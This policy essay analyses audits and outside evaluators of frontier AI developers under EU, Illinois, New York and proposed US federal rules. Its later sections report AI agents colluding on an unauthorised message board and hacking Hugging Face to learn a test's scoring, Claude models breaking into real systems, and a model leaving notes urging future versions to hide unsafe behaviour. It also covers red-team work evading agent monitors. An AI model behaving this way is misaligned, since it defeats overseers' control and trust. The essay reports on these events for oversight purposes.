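The case against X supports letting regulators run their own tests. The Commission got its best evidence on the advertising archive from its own trials, while a private auditor saw the same defects and reached a mostly favourable conclusion. But the Commission could test the archive because it was on a public website. An AI developer's unreleased models and internal test records are not publicly available, which is why the access powers in the AI Act matter.

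Private auditors can also find things that the Commission couldn't learn from product tests, such as searches on X's website. FTI reported that X's compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority within the company. X also told FTI that it had carried out a separate assessment of data-related risks, but did not provide it.

The DSA also differs from the AI Act in requiring an audit every year. This should avoid the paradox of penalties, in which a regulator inspects less as fines rise, but the accounting firms have partly undone this benefit by withholding conclusions. Under the AI Act, the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model, and an AI Office with few staff and no obvious scandal to investigate may seldom do so. The Code's external evaluations partly make up for this, but only for developers that sign it.

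The DSA's clearest advantage over the Code is that its audit reports are public. Holznagel and Albert could therefore criticise the auditors, and anyone can compare FTI's conclusions with BDO's. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full safety report and the external evaluators' findings, and the developer publishes a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

The Commission's record under the DSA gives little reason to expect more openness. According to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026), it applies a general presumption against disclosing its evidence. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision on X in January 2026, and the Commission published it only in May (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU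 institutions, found maladministration in the Commission's failure to examine X's risk assessment individually before refusing to release it (Agence Europe, *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*).

The Commission could combine the strengths of both laws by rerunning a sample of the external evaluators' tests, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did with pollution readings, and publishing how closely the results matched. Article 92 may not allow routine retests, because the Commission must first find the developer's information insufficient or be investigating a systemic risk. But developers could agree to them in a revised Code.

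## Illinois's annual audit of frontier AI developers

Illinois will be the first US state to both require outside audits of frontier AI developers and fine them for false safety claims. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. Most of the text follows California's SB 53, but California requires no audit.

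The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", defined by the same thresholds as in California: more than 10^26 training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million. In July 2026 only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Each company needs only one audit a year, however many models it has, so the number of audits should grow more slowly than the work each one involves.

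The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The ban on false statements applies as soon as the Act takes effect, so throughout 2027 Illinois, like California, will penalize false statements without assigning anyone to check for them. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, and the first public report may not appear until late 2028 or later.

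### What the auditor has to do

| Subject | What SB 315 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | Who decides whether an auditor is competent |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest of either company in the other, and no fee that depends on the result | Consulting work, long tenure, and staff who move between the two |
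| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Whether "materials" include the model itself or interviews with staff |
| Internal controls | A detailed assessment, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority | What good controls look like |
| Deviations | A description of each material deviation, the reason for it, and any recommendations | What counts as material, and whether the developer must act on the advice |
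| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving the report | How much a developer can reasonably redact |
| Delivery to the state | The redacted report, sent to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | How officials would get the full version |

The auditor must also describe its methods and the information it reviewed, name its staff and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

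The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the conflict-of-interest rules are looser than the EU's rules for platform audits. An Illinois auditor could sell the developer consulting services during the audit and keep the client for 20 years. The access rule is stronger, but the developer can impose security measures, including limits on taking notes, copying documents or removing them from its offices. These limits protect real secrets, but they also mean that an auditor may have little to show an investigator a year later except its own report.

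Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an auditor reviewing internal controls might look for a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, board oversight, a written procedure for escalating incidents, and a process for approving changes to the framework.

### Which duties the audit covers

Lawyers have read the scope of the audit in different ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Cooley, a law firm, describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini (2026) describe an audit of the framework requirements. The enrolled text is narrower than the first reading and wider than the second. It calls for an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains:

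- the duty to publish a framework and comply with it
- the transparency report for each new model
- regular summaries, sent to the state, of catastrophic risks from models the developer uses internally
- the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework

The duties to report critical safety incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. However, a later clause says Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its own only if that regime requires audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment, which suggests that some drafters thought the Illinois audit covered both. The audit duty is worded clearly enough that it should prevail. In practice the difference may be modest, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and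 responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it.

The last item on the list matters most for combining audits with penalties. If a developer publishes a false 99% refusal rate for requests about pathogens, it has probably breached Section 10, and the auditor's conclusion on compliance should reflect that. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any test or look for false statements, so an auditor could rely on asking managers whether they had made any.

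No one is responsible for judging whether a developer's framework is good enough. As in California, the developer decides what to promise in its framework, and the auditor reports only whether the framework covers the required topics and whether the developer followed it. The auditor's recommendations concern compliance, and the state agency has no power to approve or reject a framework. A developer that runs nine of the ten demanding tests it promised can therefore get a worse report than one that promised a single weak test and ran it.

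### An unperformed test, from discovery to fine

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether each model will help users culture pathogens before releasing it, and to repeat the test after any further training. In March 2028 the company releases a model. Its transparency report gives a 99% refusal rate and states that the company completed every test in its framework. But the figure comes from an earlier version of the model. The team trained the model further in the final week and did not repeat the test.

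That autumn, the auditor lists the tests that the framework required for the release and asks for the log of each one. One log is missing, and an engineer explains that there wasn't time. This is about the easiest kind of violation to find, because the auditor only has to compare a promise with a record, not judge whether the test was any good. An auditor who read only the published documents would still have missed it.

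The auditor then decides whether the omission is material. If it is, the report must describe it and give the company's reason, but the auditor can still conclude that the developer "substantially complied". The EU's platform audit is stricter, because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The Act doesn't require the report to mention an omission that the auditor considers immaterial.

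The developer receives the report first and, before publishing it and sending it to the state, may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed. For example, it might argue that details of a pathogen test are dangerous to publish, and state officials could then learn that a "required assessment" was missing but not which one. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions in that case. The Act also exempts any unredacted reports or auditor's notes in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected investigators to obtain some, presumably by subpoena.

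Only the Attorney General can sue over the missing test, and could claim both that the developer broke its own framework and that its transparency report contained a false statement. As in California, the good-faith exception covers only the false statement. The engineer's explanation would help the state overcome that exception, especially if whoever wrote the transparency report had also heard the explanation.

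A court could impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The Act doesn't specify whether two violations in the same case count as a first and a second. If they do, the developer would owe at most $4 million for both. If skipping the test won it the $20 million contract from the earlier examples, it would still be $16 million ahead, even if the auditor missed nothing. If a first violation has a 60% chance of being detected and proved, the maximum fine deters it only when the developer expects to gain less than $600,000.

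The finding could have more serious consequences for the developer outside Illinois. California and New York also require large developers to follow their published frameworks, and most will presumably use one framework for all three states. The California Attorney General could read the Illinois audit report on the developer's website and open a case, so California would get some of the benefit of an audit that its own law doesn't require. Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. That would let a developer find the missing test and run it late, which is good for safety even if the state never learns of it.

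A developer that expects several bad findings might also save money by skipping the audit, because failing to hold one carries the same maximum fine as a single bad finding, $1 million the first time. Illinois officials would at least notice, unlike New York City's with hiring-tool audits, because they will know which developers owe a report. Large frontier developers must register with the state from 2027 or face a fine of $1,000 a day, and the agency will publish a list of those that have registered.

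### When the auditor is wrong

If the auditor overlooks the missing log, the Act imposes no penalty on it, because every fine in the Act falls on developers. Illinois has no licence to revoke and no equivalent of the body that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The Act preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a dishonest auditor could still face a fraud case and a careless one could face a contract claim from its client, though a developer is unlikely to sue over a report that was too favourable.

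A wrong report can also make a false statement harder to punish. Suppose the developer announces that it followed its framework throughout 2028 and cites the clean audit. If the state later discovers the skipped test, the developer will argue that its statement was reasonable because it relied on an independent expert. That argument should fail if managers knew about the skipped test. If they didn't, the lenient audit may have given the company a defence it wouldn't otherwise have had. The state could still bring the claim that the developer broke its framework, where this defence is not available.

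### Auditing standards for a subject that has few

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". To American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They explain how to plan an audit, gather enough evidence and document it, and an AI auditor could borrow much of this. Accountants have separate attestation standards for other subjects, under which they should accept a job only if the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria must, among other things, lead competent people to reasonably consistent results. A criterion such as "We repeat the pathogen test after any further training" meets that condition, but "We apply safeguards proportionate to risk" probably doesn't, so a conscientious accountant would have to exclude it or ask the developer to define it.

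Three newer standards were written for AI, and each covers a different part of the job:

- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, check its own work and correct problems. Applied to the missing test, it would help an auditor judge whether the company had a procedure for catching omissions. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.
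- ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the bodies that certify companies against 42001, and covers matters such as the competence and impartiality of their staff. It could help a developer choose an auditor, but an audit under SB 315 checks different requirements from a 42001 certification.
- AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. It would be useful if the auditor wanted to run the missing test itself, and much less so for judging whether management had kept its promises.

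An auditor could combine all of these and still have no rule for deciding when a skipped test is material. Two competent firms could examine the same developer and disagree, and the Act makes no one responsible for resolving the disagreement. Without more specific criteria, auditors will probably rely on the developer's own definitions, as EY did when it audited Facebook under the EU's platform law.

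### Objections and replies

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that no standards existed for these audits. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's chief sponsor in the House, replied that there were auditors able to do the work, according to Capitol News Illinois. His reply doesn't address the objection, because capable auditors without agreed criteria can still produce reports that nobody can compare. A better reply is that standards rarely appear before someone has to use them, and that delaying the audit until 2028 gives auditors time to write some.

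The same gap is a reason to worry that the audit will become a checkbox exercise, since an auditor can do everything SB 315 requires without forming a view on whether the model is safe. Compliance checks are still useful when frameworks contain specific promises, and one would have caught the test that the hypothetical developer above skipped. But SB 315 gives developers a reason to make fewer such promises. The compulsory assessment of internal controls is the best protection against this, because an auditor can criticise a company whose safety staff have no authority even if its framework promises very little.

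The supply of auditors is a more practical problem. Latham & Watkins expect the requirements to shrink the pool considerably at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Under the White House accord, large developers will be looking for auditors a year before Illinois requires them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) points out that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The gap is also easier to fill because the law lets an accounting firm qualify by contracting safety experts, and there are few developers to audit. But a small market makes each auditor more dependent on its clients, a problem that more time won't solve.

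The delay came from amendments that also clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Capitol News Illinois reports that the changes addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency.

The third objection is that Illinois is acting against federal policy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The Justice Department then set up a task force to argue that such laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise illegal (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit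 by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law (CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*).

By July there had been no federal challenge to the California or New York laws, but Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit may leave Illinois more exposed to one. The Colorado case is a poor guide because the department's argument there concerned rules on discrimination, which SB 315 doesn't contain. xAI's argument that Colorado forces companies to speak on contentious issues is somewhat more relevant, because Illinois makes developers publish criticism of themselves.

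The Act is politically harder to attack than most. Both parties voted for it, and it was endorsed by OpenAI, one of the companies with the most obvious reason to sue. It also provides a way to resolve the conflict by letting a developer comply with an equivalent federal regime instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar provisions, but only Illinois requires the federal regime to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. In September, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul joined 25 other attorneys general in asking Congress for federal oversight of safety testing that would preserve the states' power to supervise the industry (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026)).

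### New York's public evaluators

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included a yearly independent audit of developers' safety protocols. Lawmakers had already agreed to model the law on California's, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced that version in 2026, does not require an audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same thresholds, ban on false statements and maximum fines as Illinois's law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

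New York is relying on public staff instead. DIGIT, a new office inside the state's financial regulator, will oversee large developers, which pay its costs. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. On 17 November the state's Attorney General also announced a unit to enforce AI laws (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)).

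The centre could tell a developer that its framework is too weak, which nobody in Illinois has to do, and it doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. But the RAISE Act's transparency and reporting rules give the centre no right to enter a company or read its test logs. In the case of the skipped pathogen test, New York's reviewers would see a sound framework and a transparency report in which the company claimed to have followed it, while the Illinois auditor would see that the log was missing. The two states have covered each other's gaps, apparently without planning to, and a developer that operates in both will face both checks.

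### Government evaluators in the federal proposals

Members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a developer that skipped a test might have to run it before earning anything from the model. The delay could easily cost more than Illinois's $3 million.

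The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, differs most from the Illinois model. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These evaluators would have no clients to lose, and by working at the company all year they could notice a skipped test before a release instead of six months after it. But a government can neglect its own inspections, whereas Illinois requires developers to get an audit every year. The government would also have to compete with private firms to hire experts.

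None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit if one of them passed. Developers may not be able to use the SAFE AI Act to satisfy Illinois, because the state accepts a federal regime only if it requires "independent third-party audits", and the work of a resident government evaluator might not qualify. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028, when Illinois's first auditors should already be at work.

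## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Illinois won't require an audit until 2028, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already voluntarily brought in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its systems, documents or staff. A company that volunteers for an audit can decide what the auditor sees and publishes, and it doesn't have to invite the auditor back.

### How Anthropic's terms compare with OpenAI's

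Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

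Ten days later, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the public can't see some safety evidence because it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but an evaluator can examine it and publish a reasoned conclusion.

On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will test whether models covertly work against their developers, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* give details of Anthropic's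 terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cover OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, model architecture | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment; Apollo has a team of six |
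| Choice of staff to interview | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to; Apollo can suggest names |
| Duration | Since October 2026 | Four months for Apollo; OpenAI calls all four agreements a first phase |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Specific questions for each assessor, such as misbehaviour in one training run |
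| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, with limits on what it may report from conversations |
| Payment | None; METR accepts access and free use of models | None to METR; unclear for the others |

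The limits on publishing what employees say in conversation could matter most. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a promised safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the test logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

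If an engineer whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. The rule helps OpenAI protect secrets and correct misunderstandings, but it will also discourage employees from reporting things their managers would rather keep quiet. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

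Anthropic gives its other evaluators less than it gives METR. Under its planned three-tier system, first-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier. Apollo's terms with OpenAI look most like Anthropic's second tier, so comparing OpenAI's agreements only with Anthropic's METR agreement exaggerates the gap between the companies.

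### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the agreements fall well short of this. She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept this promise, though he welcomes the agreements and considers all four assessors good choices.

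OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

The lack of standards is a weak explanation for the gap. Altman's promise set its own standard, since OpenAI knows what its employees can see, and Anthropic had announced something similar a month earlier. The claim that this is only a first phase is a better defence, because Altman may still keep his pledge later. OpenAI's agreement with METR also gives METR real freedom to set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

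### Six days at OpenAI

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that they needed six days over three visits. After they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, the records of what the agents wrote and did, OpenAI gave them a more complete set on the last visit.

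About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and more than half of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI's test was scored, not stealing the answers, so securing the answers better would not remove the motive for an attack. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, but working out why required access to transcripts inside OpenAI.

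OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, according to the Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents had been hacking other systems for about two months. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole period, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report on the one week. For the rest of the two months, the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account.

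The incomplete transcripts are an example of the completeness problem. The investigators noticed that some records were missing and got them, but that doesn't establish that they had everything.

OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the report's wording, organisation and emphasis in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had cut no other material that their conclusions depended on. Both groups defended the findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

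Auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to be lenient, because a plant could hire someone else the next year. METR takes no fee from OpenAI, but it could lose access. Its openness about this pressure makes the report more credible, though readers can't tell how a less cautious version would have read.

Longer visits with a narrower purpose have produced more concrete results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week test at Anthropic in March also found several. The company can easily verify such findings by repeating the attack and checking whether its monitor catches it.

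Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

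### What METR could not rule out at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with several separate claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to cause harm without being noticed.
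- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably help to prevent it.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its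 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An audit that reported only whether it agreed with the company would have recorded this as a success for Anthropic. The reasons matter more than the verdict because models keep getting more capable. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, each new model weakens the argument, and better monitoring or alignment has to keep the risk low instead. The review appeared about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to.

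Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, without the access that METR's embedded team received in October. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but readers would not necessarily have known if it had blocked one.

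METR had much better access for a second project, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

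METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The public risk report alone would have given readers little basis for this criticism.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it lists what METR could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn different conclusions from it.

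Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, whose redaction terms are meant to be narrower.

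McCandlish's argument justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator who could read it in confidence. Neither company's announced terms include a promise to send unredacted findings to a public authority. An investigator trying to determine whether Anthropic's risk report was misleading would have to ask Anthropic for the evidence or subpoena it. Even with the evidence, finding that a report understated something would fall far short of proving deception, particularly when the experts are unsure how to interpret the data.

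### When the auditor relies on the model under investigation

The investigators said it would have been "completely infeasible" to read every transcript of the Hugging Face attack by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. One investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

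Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was mostly "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. For example, if an agent had written that it had permission to use a password, the model reading the transcript might have accepted this without checking. Such mistakes don't require intent to deceive, but they are worse than random errors because they all favour the agents under investigation.

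GPT-5.6 Sol could also have deceived the investigators deliberately. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks future investigators probably will. UA.News reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This is a reason to be cautious about using it to help investigate its own conduct.

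A shared model also makes a second check less valuable. Suppose a company's monitor misses 20% of serious incidents, and so does the auditor's. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of incidents get past both. If the auditor uses the same model and it makes the same mistakes, 20% get past both, and the audit catches nothing new. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 12% get past both.

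The same problem arises inside Anthropic. Its larger search for break-ins narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. In one section of its risk report, Claude also reviews the company's assessment of Claude's own risks. Claude's approval is not independent evidence that Claude is safe, though it may well spot errors that people miss.

An auditor could use another company's model instead, though the audited company may not want a competitor to process its confidential transcripts. Running an openly available model on the audited company's own computers avoids this problem, but that model may be less capable. With either option, the auditor's model may still make the same mistakes as the audited company's model, because models from different developers can have similar weaknesses.

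People can also check a random sample by hand. But if they read 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts and found nothing that Claude had missed, it could still have missed something in up to about 0.3% of the full set, or more than 27,000 transcripts, at the 95% confidence level. Planting transcripts of known break-ins would test the model more efficiently. If it found 45 of 50, the auditor would have a rough estimate of what share of real break-ins it misses. The estimate fails if the model can tell which transcripts are planted, and Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

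### Disputes over the evaluators' neutrality

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because nobody can study an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

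Goodfire, a company, has a closer relationship with OpenAI. Its work will mainly be for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

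Companies can also question an evaluator's neutrality. Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and a developer could argue that someone so alarmed will interpret evidence too pessimistically. METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against this, since METR agreed in both that the risk was low.

The developers complain mainly about confidentiality. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic has dealt with the risk by separating METR's embedded team from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects.

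Banning evaluators from working at two labs at the same time would harm the public. There are few capable evaluators, and one that can work for only one developer at a time depends more on that developer. It also can't use what it has learned at one company to recognise a weak safeguard at another.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, independent control over their findings and protection from retaliation. To make much difference, that protection would have to stop companies from cutting off future access, and a voluntary agreement can hardly guarantee that.

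### A White House accord without a penalty

President Trump and the leaders of large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord contains four safety measures, including review by an independent external auditor or evaluator. It does not explain how to conduct these reviews. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalty for a company that breaks it.

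Under a timetable the White House announced on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired in December will have to agree on criteria with the company or wait for the standards. A company could also meet the December deadline long before anyone completes an audit, because the deadline is for hiring the auditor.

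The accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its four agreements, according to ITPro. But it sets no minimum access, so a company could satisfy its wording by hiring one firm to answer one narrow question. Breaking the accord carries no fine, so F in Becker's condition consists only of any damage to the company's reputation. More thorough audits can still increase that damage, which may be substantial for companies that want governments and large businesses as customers.

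### Whether a broken promise counts as deception

Laws against false claims could supply the penalty that the accord lacks, but a broken promise is not automatically a false statement. Altman may have intended to provide employee-like access when he promised it in September. The promise was deceptive only if OpenAI did not intend to keep it at the time, and proving that would probably take internal messages. It would be easier to bring a case if a company falsely announced that its evaluators already had employee-like access, because that is a claim about the present.

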